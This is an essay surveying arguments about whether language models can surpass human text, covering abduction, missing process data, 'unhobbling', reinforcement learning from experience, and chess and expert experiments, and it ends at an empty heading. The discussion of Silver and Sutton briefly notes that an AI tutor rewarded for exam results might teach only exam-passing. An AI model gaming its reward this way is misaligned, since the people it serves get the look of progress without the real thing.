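Peirce used a bag of beans to illustrate the difference between deduction, induction and abduction. If you know that every bean in the bag is white and you take out a handful, you can deduce that the handful will be white. Of the three, only deduction guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true. If you don't know what is in the bag and several handfuls turn out white, you can infer by induction that all the beans are. In abduction, you guess an explanation for something puzzling. For example, you find white beans on the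 table, know that the bag contains white beans, and guess that these came from it.

Zahavy's definition of abduction also includes inventing a new rule, such as a law of physics, to explain what the existing rules don't. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that language models can do the easier kind, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. He thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has put into words.

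His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to the pull of an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's inertial mass (its resistance to being pushed) equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. Measurements of starlight bending near the Sun, which did most to confirm Einstein's theory, came several years after he finished it.

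Newton's theory predicts the motions of the planets almost perfectly, so Zahavy argues that training a system to predict them would not have led it to rethink space and time. Favoring the simplest explanation wouldn't have helped much either, because adding a planet to explain the remaining errors is simpler than replacing ordinary geometry with curved spacetime, a change that complicates the theory before simplifying it.

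Einstein used thought experiments to arrive at the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration can't be told apart inside a small enough space. He realised that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and that someone in a lift accelerating through empty space would feel as if gravity were pulling them down. Zahavy believes the idea depended on simulating a bodily sensation, and a language model has no sensations to simulate. He therefore suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, such as those generated by DeepMind's Genie, where a system could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

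### Replies to Zahavy

Zahavy concedes that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy also thinks an AI could have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. He even counts proposing a theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's as deduction.

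These concessions weaken the claim that Einstein had no error to work from. The positions of the planets gave him little reason to be dissatisfied, but two successful theories contradicted each other, and anyone could read about both. A language model trains on that literature, not just on those positions. It also doesn't need a prediction error to start thinking about a problem, because its parameters usually stay fixed while it reasons. Physicists had also known the central fact, that everything falls at the same rate, for centuries. Zahavy can still argue that someone had to see that fact as a principle on which to build a theory, and that neither the data nor the contradiction led there automatically.

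Most of the published replies question whether this step requires a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts proportional to the radiation's frequency. The proposal contradicted classical physics, and Planck didn't reach it by imagining a bodily sensation. Balani and Panda think he was driven by classical physics' absurd prediction that a hot object should give off infinite energy. Historians generally put more weight on new infrared measurements that the accepted formula didn't fit. If they are right, Planck had a prediction error to work from, so his case doesn't answer Zahavy's point about error, though it is still a good example of a jump that needed no body.

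Balani and Panda also don't think language models can give up a basic assumption. They argue that a system will do so only if being wrong carries a physical penalty for it, and a language model uses no more energy on a false answer than on a true one. They cite tests in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 100% of familiar problems right and 17% of unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next token hardly changed. This suggests that the model couldn't tell when it was likely to be wrong. The tests don't show that a physical penalty would have helped, and Balani and Panda say they haven't tested that.

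They also report Zheng-Xin's reply that Einstein's route wasn't the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, and reached the same equations mostly by deduction. So existing theory can lead to general relativity without the idea of a falling observer. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1907, and Feynman knew which equations he was looking for. His derivation shows that the theory follows from other axioms, but not where someone in Einstein's position would have got them.

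Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes an actual model that was given a diagram from research on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the diagram's mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of distant galaxies, then verified the match. Farmer calls this "identity abduction", a guess that two apparently different structures are the same. He says that one such case would refute the view that abduction always requires a body, but wouldn't show that models are creative in general. The model's step was also much smaller than Einstein's, because both structures were already in the literature. But Balani and Panda note that the equivalence principle might itself be an identity of this kind, since it treats two sorts of mass as one quantity.

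Farmer also considers a weaker version of Zahavy's claim, that a reasoner may not need a body of its own as long as its concepts come from people who had bodies. Language models would already meet that condition, because they learn from what those people wrote.

Having a body clearly isn't enough to produce an insight like Einstein's. Every physicist of his time knew what falling felt like, but only he saw that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He could explain this in a few sentences, and readers who had never been in an accelerating lift understood him. The sensation of falling may have helped him find the idea, but that doesn't make the sensation necessary.

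Experiments have so far tested only parts of the question. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) uses problems whose stated conditions rule out the obvious default answer and leave only one correct one. It reports that several models could drop the default and find the correct answer. But the researchers supplied the conditions, and choosing them was the part of Einstein's work that Zahavy thinks models can't do. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's proposed limit "debated", now that laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses by the AI system Co-Scientist. But useful hypotheses aren't necessarily new axioms. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it came up with the equivalence principle, but there may be too little text from that time to train a capable model.

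### Finished work and false starts

Newman and Yudkowsky both argue from the fact that a page often contains an answer without the work that produced it. Yudkowsky thinks this pushes a model to become better than the writer, while Newman thinks it deprives the model of what it most needs to learn. Models are trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories, but on nothing about how Conan Doyle devised the plots. They are trained on computer code that works, but not on the debugging that made it work.

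Newman gives the example of 3,523 × 5,573 = 19,633,679. GPT-4, the best model available when he wrote, got this product wrong in all ten of his attempts. Schools teach children a method for long multiplication and have them practise it, rather than expecting them to learn it from a list of correct answers.

Longer work depends even more on steps that the result doesn't show. Someone writing a textbook may realise halfway through a chapter that it relies on an idea from a later one, and go back to change the outline. The published book shows only the final order. A model that always adds the next word to a draft has been trained on few examples of going back. Newman doubted that splitting the job into steps beforehand would help, because nobody can foresee all the steps of a difficult task.

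Some text records how people worked. Programmers keep every version of their code, and people on internet forums argue their way towards answers. Einstein even published the flawed 1913 version of his theory. But these records are patchy and usually leave out what people thought between versions. Newman describes a Google experiment that trained a model on the edits programmers made while writing code. The model started from an empty file and built a program step by step, much as a developer would. But the training data couldn't show what a programmer was thinking during five minutes away from the keyboard. Newman also expected a system that imitates people's steps to be limited to their level of skill.

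He thought practice was a better way past that limit. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict their next move 57% of the time. It then played thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. Newman wasn't sure this would work for ordinary tasks. A game of Go has a clear winner, but a novel is hard to score. A model that gets one score at the end of a long task also has much less to learn from than one that gets a signal for every word.

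Newman also listed ways he might be wrong. One was that language models would learn to work through a complex problem step by step in words, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples. He was "fairly skeptical" of that. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models that do much the same. These models produce their own false starts, so developers don't have to find them in human text.

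This is the best reply to Newman, though it partly supports him. He expected models would need to train on the process of solving problems, and developers did add such training. He underestimated how soon they would manage it, and how much of the process a model could work out for itself once it had a way to check its answers. His doubts have held up better for work such as novels, because no program can check whether a novel is good.

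## The case that human text is only the first stage

Like Newman, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner looked to AlphaGo for a way past imitation, in his June 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He thought that GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence of a bright high-school student but was "hobbled" in applying it. He expected that fixing this would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. He also thought that models would need a new way to learn once human text ran short, and that it would let them surpass people. In 2024 he had much better evidence for his claim about hobbling than for his claim about a new way to learn.

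### Abilities a model has but can't use

Aschenbrenner compares a model without a chain of thought to a person who has to answer a hard maths question with the first thing that comes to mind. He estimates that a chain of thought improves answers to maths and reasoning problems as much as training the model with over ten times the computing power would. He measures several other changes in the same way.

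Training on human ratings did even more by this measure. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

Scaffolding, which is software that organises several calls to a model, also helped. One call makes a plan, another proposes solutions and another criticises them. With simple scaffolding, GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on a set of coding problems. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, GPT-4 fixed about 2% of them alone and between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a program that let it work as a software agent. The research group Epoch AI surveyed techniques of this kind and found that they typically improved results on many tests as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times would.

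Aschenbrenner's best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR gave a set of agentic tasks to several versions of GPT-4. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released completed 20%. By mid-2024, better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised this to nearly 40%. All the versions were built on the same base model, so the improvement didn't come from pretraining.

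But this doesn't show that the ability was there all along, because OpenAI's post-training may have taught the model something new. A base model given a task may also just write more tasks, so part of the gain probably came from getting it to attempt the task. The InstructGPT result has a similar weakness, because people prefer an answer to their question over a plausible continuation of it, even if the answer comes from a model with less knowledge.

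"Unhobbling" also covers very different changes. Chain of thought fits the word best, because asking for it improves the answers without changing the model's parameters or giving it new facts. A longer context (the text a model can take in at once) lets the user supply the facts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in over a million tokens, learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after Google put a dictionary and a grammar into its context. It learned Kalamang from those books, using a skill it had acquired in training. A tool such as a calculator does work that the model may be unable to do itself. All of these changes make a model more useful, but only some reveal what it had already learned from text.

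### From minutes of thought to months

In 2024, Aschenbrenner reckoned that GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of chain of thought before it went wrong or got stuck. He wanted to know what would happen if it could use millions. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, he converted tokens into working time:

| Tokens of thought | Equivalent working time for a person |
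| --- | --- |
| Hundreds | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a day |
| Hundreds of thousands | A week |
| Millions | Several months |

A scientist who could think about a problem for only five minutes wouldn't discover much. Aschenbrenner therefore expected a huge gain from longer thinking, even if each token was no cleverer than before. To estimate it, he used a 2021 result on the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play made up for ten times less computation in training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth

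10^(4/1.2) ≈ 2,000

times more training. Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 1,000 and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He presents this as a rough guess, and it has obvious weaknesses. Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can search through possible moves and check whether they are good. There is no such check on extra thinking about a legal dispute. The rate of 100 tokens a minute is also shaky, since a lot of human thought isn't an inner monologue.

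In a footnote, Aschenbrenner explains why models couldn't yet think for long. The internet contains very little of anyone's complete train of thought over a month's work, so models had almost nothing to learn this from. He says they will need "a new kind of training". This is close to Newman's complaint that published text leaves out the process, and it doesn't fit well with the word "hobbled". Elsewhere Aschenbrenner says the model already has most of the raw ability and may need only a little reinforcement learning to start making plans and correcting its errors. Both claims could be true if a month-long project takes the same skills as a short one. But by his own account, models couldn't think for long at least partly because they hadn't learned how to from text.

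### Why he needed a second stage

Unhobbling can only bring out abilities a model gained in training, and Aschenbrenner expected ordinary pretraining to run short of new data. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which he thought was close to all the usable text on the public web. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter as much as the internet but never reach general intelligence.

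He still expected developers to get past the data wall, because models learn inefficiently from the text they have. In pretraining, a model skims a difficult maths textbook, while a student reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, and fails at some practice problems before getting one right. Aschenbrenner sees synthetic data and reinforcement learning as attempts to let models study as the student does. He also points out that most web text is poor. A model trained with as much computing power as GPT-4, but entirely on careful reasoning about hard problems, might be far more capable.

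The Kalamang example shows another gap that he hoped to close. A model can learn a lot from a book in its context but keeps none of it when the conversation ends. People turn what they have just read into lasting skill by practising. A model might do the same if it could practise on the contents of its context and training then adjusted its parameters.

Aschenbrenner's model for the whole plan is AlphaGo, which first imitated experts and then played against itself. He says that finding the equivalent of self-play for language models "will ultimately be the key to surpassing human-level intelligence". So he agrees with much of what people say about the limits of imitation. He seems to expect that a model trained only to imitate human text would stay roughly at human level however well developers unhobbled it, although it might know more than any one person and work much faster.

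In Go, self-play adds information because the rules determine who won, whatever human players would have thought of the moves. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on finding a similar source of correction outside games, one other than human writing. In 2024 he could cite rumours that every major laboratory was working on this and optimism in the industry, but very few published results.

### What happened to the five hobbles

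Aschenbrenner listed five ways in which the models of 2024 were hobbled. They mostly didn't think before they answered. They couldn't use a computer beyond a few simple tools, and they could hold only short exchanges rather than work independently for a day. They also had no long-term memory and weren't personalised to their users.

Developers have removed the first of these, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell reasoning models.

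Models can also use computers now. In April 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main methods of reinforcement learning, described prototypes that operated computers through the same screen and controls as a person (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*). By November, OpenAI was listing computer use among the tasks on which it trained its reasoning models.

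In programming, at least, models are no longer limited to short exchanges. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work coherently on one task over millions of tokens, the amount in the bottom row of Aschenbrenner's table. This probably isn't equivalent to several months of a programmer's thought, because many of those tokens are files and program output that the model has to read.

Memory has proved harder. Chatbots can save notes about a user and load them into later conversations, which gives them some memory and personalisation. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel contrasted such a model with a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what the clients like and how the company works. Sutton thinks no developer could teach a model all this beforehand,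 because the world is too big and each job has its own peculiarities.

Researchers disagree about how close continual learning is to being solved. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before founding his own company, considers it one of the last missing pieces. A commenter on the forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* was more optimistic, citing February 2026 work by the company Sakana on turning a document directly into a small update to a model. That would let a model learn the contents of a book without a long training run, though learning from a book is easier than learning from months of its own mistakes.

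Aschenbrenner was right that most of these limits were temporary, but it's less clear that he was right about what caused them. Developers taught models to reason at length and operate computers by training them on those activities, so the abilities may have been partly new.

### How the objections have held up

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), one of the more detailed replies, Trent Kannegieter objected mainly that language models can't reason and that every proposed unhobbling assumes they can. A chain of thought only helps a model that picks the right sub-questions and answers them correctly, and web access only helps a model that can judge what it finds.

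Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to avoid language, on which the best AI system had scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. He also noted that GPT-4 never got more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. A model that can write and run code can have the computer do the arithmetic, but it has to recognise that it should, which is the sort of judgement he doubted models would have.

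Kannegieter's objection to the AlphaGo comparison was better. Aschenbrenner refers readers to a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but Kannegieter points out that Karpathy warned within minutes that most language tasks lack a "reward criterion". Newman had the same worry about novels. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since shown that the second stage can work for language models, but his objection still applies to the many tasks without a reliable check.

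Kannegieter also argued that a lot of expertise isn't written down, so getting around the data wall would mean recording it for the first time. He was right that someone would have to do this, but a company could pay for at least part of it, as OpenAI later did by paying professionals to create examples of office work for GPT-6 Astra.

He also complained that Aschenbrenner mentions hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, only once in 165 pages. A research agent that invents a result and then builds on it would soon be useless. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), the language researcher Anna Rogers still counts factual accuracy among the serious problems nobody knows how to fix.

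Another critic, a self-described AI pessimist, thought that the word "hobbled" made Aschenbrenner's claims about intelligence impossible to refute. If someone found a simple task that a high-school student could do and GPT-4 couldn't, Aschenbrenner could always reply that the model was intelligent but hobbled. The critic saw chain of thought and scaffolding as just new ways of prompting that got a little more out of a model. But longer context and better post-training meant training a new model, so the critic thought it was misleading to say that they unlocked the old one.

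The critic was wrong about how little chain of thought would add, since it became much more powerful once developers trained models to use it. But that training also makes it harder to tell which abilities the model already had, which supports the rest of the complaint. The claim can still be partly tested. If a new prompt or a handful of examples brings out an ability, the model probably got it from pretraining, but if the ability appears only after a huge amount of practice, the practice probably taught at least some of it.

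The same critic objected to comparing models with schoolchildren. A preschooler can't do AI research, but she can learn what it requires and plan more of that learning herself as she grows up. GPT-4 couldn't do this, however well it did on exams. Of the objections from 2024, this one has held up best, because Sutton and Tworek think models still lack continual learning.

### Learning from consequences

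Silver and Sutton agree with Aschenbrenner that imitation won't be enough. They think AI has probably gained most of what it can from human data in mathematics, coding and science. New theorems and technologies are, by definition, not in that data. They expect the next advances to come from experience, meaning data that a system gets by acting and observing the results. This data improves as the system does, because a stronger system attempts harder things.

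Silver and Sutton don't think that reinforcement learning from human ratings escapes the limit. Suppose an assistant invents a cake recipe. An expert who rates the recipe just by reading it will reject a strange combination that happens to taste wonderful. If someone bakes the cake and says how it tasted, the assistant can learn that the combination works. They call this second kind of reward "grounded" because it measures what the action did. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a tutor, resting heart rate for a health adviser, and the measured strength of a new material.

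A single measurement makes a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could combine several according to what the user wants. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. A small amount of human judgement could then direct a large amount of learning. This wouldn't solve every problem, since a tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only how to pass exams. Silver and Sutton accept that people also game goals of this kind, and they don't promise perfect results.

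Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on human thinking 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them. Without a similar connection to the world, they write, an AI becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

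This is true of science as a whole but less clearly true of individual scientists. Einstein did no experiments to reach general relativity, and most of what he needed was already in print. A model trained on text also gets the results of millions of experiments second-hand, but it can't get the result of an experiment nobody has done from text.

Their best example of the new approach is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It first learned from around 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

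Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can check a proof quickly. A health adviser may have to wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and a drug trial takes years. Silver and Sutton mention this delay as a possible safety benefit, since it might slow down AI that improves itself. The delay is also a serious drawback for a method meant to replace text, since developers can train a model on trillions of tokens of text.

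### Whether text is a good place to start

In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton propose "building on today's strong foundations", and AlphaProof started from human proofs. Aschenbrenner could accept nearly all of this. The disagreement appears in what each of them later said and did.

Patel suggested to Sutton that language models are a good starting point because imitation gives them a good prior, meaning a reasonable first guess about how to approach a problem. The model then gets some answers right and can learn from experience which ones they are. Sutton disagreed. He said a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be something that counts as true, and a language model in use gets no feedback on whether its answers were right. He added that it predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen, which is what a world model would predict.

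Patel replied that models trained to solve maths problems do have a goal, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation. He said it has to learn the consequences of physical actions by acting.

Simple arithmetic supports Patel. Reinforcement learning can't start without some successful attempts. Suppose that a problem has one correct solution, 20 tokens long. A network that has learned nothing chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, so its chance of writing the solution is

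(1/50,000)^20 ≈ 1/10^94

An untrained network attempting a mathematics problem will never succeed, so training will have nothing to reinforce. A model that has read a lot of mathematics might succeed once in a hundred attempts, which is plenty to learn from. Real problems can have many correct solutions, but far too few for the untrained network to find one by chance.

Go doesn't have this difficulty. When two copies of a program play each other, one of them wins however badly they both play, so even the first game contains a success. This guarantee of a winner, which few tasks outside games have, helps explain why AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero could learn without human games.

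Sutton's partial answer is that a system doesn't have to wait for the final reward. He helped develop temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns a value function, a running prediction of how well things will turn out. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and taking a piece raises the estimate to 60%, the increase of 0.1 serves as an immediate reward for the move. Someone starting a company can likewise learn from signs of progress years before any payout. The system can also learn from everything it senses by predicting what each action will lead to, whether or not a reward follows. This plausibly explains how a squirrel learns where to find nuts. But a system that has never completed a mathematical proof has no basis for predicting that it is getting closer to one, so it still needs a source for its value function.

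Sutton's main reason for avoiding human text is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more and more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. He told Patel that people could in principle start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become too attached to the human knowledge to give it up. AlphaZero fits the pattern because it learned without any human games and did better than AlphaGo. AlphaProof and the reasoning models are exceptions so far, because they started from human work and improved through practice. Sutton can reply that a method that starts without human work may yet overtake them.

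Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought children learn a great deal by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out from scratch how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

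However, animals such as squirrels can't prove theorems, and imitation saves an enormous amount of work. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask agrees with Sutton about babies and animals but argues that he ignores this saving. Discarding what people already know would mean repeating much of biological and cultural evolution by computer, and evolution took billions of years, with huge numbers of animals learning at the same time.

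Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which uses "no pre-training, no human data", according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. That goes well beyond the paper he wrote with Sutton. He credits human data with giving AI an amazing shortcut, but compares it to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion, which reflects investors' confidence in Silver and his record more than any evidence about the method.

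Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and considers synthetic data "a big mistake". But he thinks catastrophic forgetting, in which networks that learn something new often lose what they knew before, is "totally curable".

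### When human knowledge is the subject

Rogers thinks people have misread Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton warned researchers not to build their own understanding of chess or speech into a system. Language models are consistent with this warning in one sense, because nobody programs grammar into them. But they depend on far more human knowledge than the older systems did, because people wrote the training text. On this reading, their success doesn't show that computing power can replace human knowledge.

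Rogers also thinks games are a misleading guide. A Go program can produce as many games as it likes, choose which positions to practise, and trust every result. Somebody has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She doesn't think synthetic text solves the problem either. In her slides for the same argument, she says it can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. A model can write thousands of examples of how to summarise an article, and these will teach another model what a summary looks like, but the first model can't invent the facts in the articles.

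AlphaProof is an exception because a computer checked each of its new proofs, so they did contain new content. But no program can check by calculation alone what a new slang word means or how a court interpreted a contract last week, because these are facts about what people think and do. Rogers concludes that a system will always depend on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it has to model, and will need fresh contributions as the world changes. She wants developers to reward the people who contribute.

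She also has practical doubts about learning from experience. A Go program can lose a million games without harming anyone, but if a company trains its customer-service chatbot by trial and error on real customers, those customers suffer from its errors.

Her argument is strong against the idea that a system could discover everything about the human world for itself, but it doesn't show that the system must start with a huge collection of text. Silver and Sutton point out in a footnote that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, they write, but its experience includes people. An agent that lived and worked among humans could in principle learn their language and customs the same way, though it would still be learning from people.

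## Whether a model can outdo the people it imitates

A model that learns from people can end up better than they are. This is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody knows how skilled its millions of writers were. Researchers have therefore trained models on data from teachers whose skill they had measured or set. In several of these experiments, the model beat every one of its teachers without any reinforcement learning.

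### A chess model that beat its teachers

The best-known test uses chess. People record chess games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so a model can learn to play just by predicting the next character. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, which is weak, and two others from players rated up to 1,300 and 1,500. The models saw the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

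Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The first model reached a rating of about 1,450 and the second about 1,500. The first model's rating was about 450 points above that of the best players it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, it would score about 93% of the points in a match against them. The third model did no better than the best players it had learned from.

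The first two models managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. At a temperature of τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first move's probability rises to 66%, and at 0.1 to over 99%. Zhang and colleagues used temperatures as low as 0.001, at which the model almost always plays the move it rates most likely.

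### Why a crowd can beat its best member

Lowering the temperature works like holding a vote among the players a model has learned from. The model gives each move roughly the probability that a randomly chosen player would make it, so a lower temperature makes it favor the move that the most players would choose.

Suppose that there are two possible moves, that each player finds the right one 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Three players who take a vote are right if all three find the move or exactly two do:

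0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 players, it is right about 98% of the time, although no player is right more than 60% of the time. But if all the players make mistakes in the same positions, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

A model can choose the right move even when most players miss it. If 40% of players find it and the others split evenly between six blunders, only 10% make each blunder. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, the model will make it almost every time at a low temperature, and do worse than an average player.

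At a temperature of 1, the model copies a random player at each move instead of taking a vote among the players. Its expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a perfect predictor whose teachers are all equally likely to have supplied any given move. This is consistent with the earlier point that a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes. A program can reduce those mistakes by changing how it picks from the predictions, without changing the model.

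Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a small number of positions. It raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

The voting explanation is incomplete, because most positions after about the sixteenth move appear only once in the data and so have only one vote. To benefit from other players' choices there, the network has to generalise from different positions that call for similar moves. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in the network's internal vectors, which grouped positions partly by which side was winning.

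### When the teachers share a mistake

Zhang and colleagues think the third model didn't outplay the people it learned from because their games were less varied. A player rated 1,000 may be like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but a 1,500 player differs from a 2,000 player in more than random errors. In common positions, the games with the 1,500 limit did show less variety than the others, but these positions were mainly openings and endgames, so the evidence is indirect. Alternatively, a network this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much past 1,500 whatever it learns from.

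More recently, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to problems of a given type all contained the same kind of error.

A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and split the other 50% among all the possible wrong ones. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. Three smaller models gave it less than 50%, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the training data. With consistent errors, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43% and 49%, slightly below 50% mainly because the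 wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

Each problem had only two solutions, so the larger model couldn't have found the correct one by picking the more common answer. It had to use what the correct solutions to different problems had in common. Krestnikov expected to show that models favor correct solutions because they are easier to compress, but both of his tests of that idea failed. He also found one consistent error that the models partly avoided, and he can't explain why. The experiment is small, but it suggests that prediction alone does little to correct a mistake that most writers make in the same way.

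### Choosing an expert and combining what experts know

Voting treats all the teachers alike, but real writers know about different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can beat its teachers: removing their random errors, relying on the right expert for each question, and combining facts that no single expert knows. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote simple sentences about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining.

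To test whether a model can remove the errors of the experts it imitates, they gave each expert correct beliefs about a random share of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% of them right at a temperature of zero, because the right answer usually had more support than any single wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

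Relying on the right expert can help even at a temperature of 1, as long as people write more about what they know. Suppose that a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and that a doctor is right about 50% of legal questions and 90% of medical ones. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that reproduces their answers in those proportions is right

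0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

of the time on both subjects. If they write equally often about everything, the model is back at 70%. In the experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Some real subjects are much less favourable. Plenty of people without medical training write about diets, for example.

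Combining facts from different experts was the hardest. If one expert knows which town a singer came from and another knows who that town's mayor is, neither alone can name the mayor of the singer's home town. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples in which a single expert had combined two facts. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that needed facts from two experts. A simple guessing strategy would have got 20%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it got over 60%.

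These combined answers are the closest the experiments come to new knowledge, and all of them followed from facts in the training text. Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. So imitation can produce a model that is better than its best teacher, but none of these experiments shows a model acquiring knowledge that its sources neither contained nor implied.

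Existing text may imply many things that no one has noticed, though. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson saw that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. He had found no paper that connected the two findings. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported it for some patients. No person can read enough to find all such connections. A model that combined facts reliably could find many of them, but the 34% result suggests that a model can learn two facts and still fail to connect them.

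### Predicting text better than people do

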